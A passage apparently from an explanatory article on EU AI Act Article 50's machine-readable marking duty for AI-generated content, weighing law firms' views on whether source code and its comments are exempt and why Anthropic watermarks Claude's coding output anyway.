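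The companies are responding to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, its second paragraph has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's final Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out practical steps for complying. The Code is voluntary (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*).

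Source code appears to be exempt from the marking duty. In its summary of the Commission's final guidelines, the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists "source code (broadly defined)" among the exceptions, along with captions, translations and light editing. The firm adds that public and consumer-facing AI isn't eligible for "these carve-outs". Read literally, this means that code generated by a public chatbot wouldn't be exempt. But the sentence follows an exception for systems used only inside an organisation, and may apply only to that exception.

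The reason for the exemption supports the narrower reading. Another law firm, William Fry, says the guidelines treat source code as a technical output rather than content that could mislead people. That reason applies equally to code from a public chatbot. The firm thinks the exemption probably covers comments inside the code, but not separate documentation or explanations. It seems to be discussing the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), which appeared in May, so the final wording may differ.

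A different rule in Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's final guidelines (2026) exempt coding assistants available only to professional developers from this rule, because such users already know what they are using. The exemption doesn't settle whether the code itself needs a mark.

If the law firms are right, Anthropic doesn't have to watermark the comments in Claude's programs. It does so anyway because it builds the watermark into the model's output as a whole, and a single reply from a coding assistant often mixes exempt code with explanations that the Act covers.
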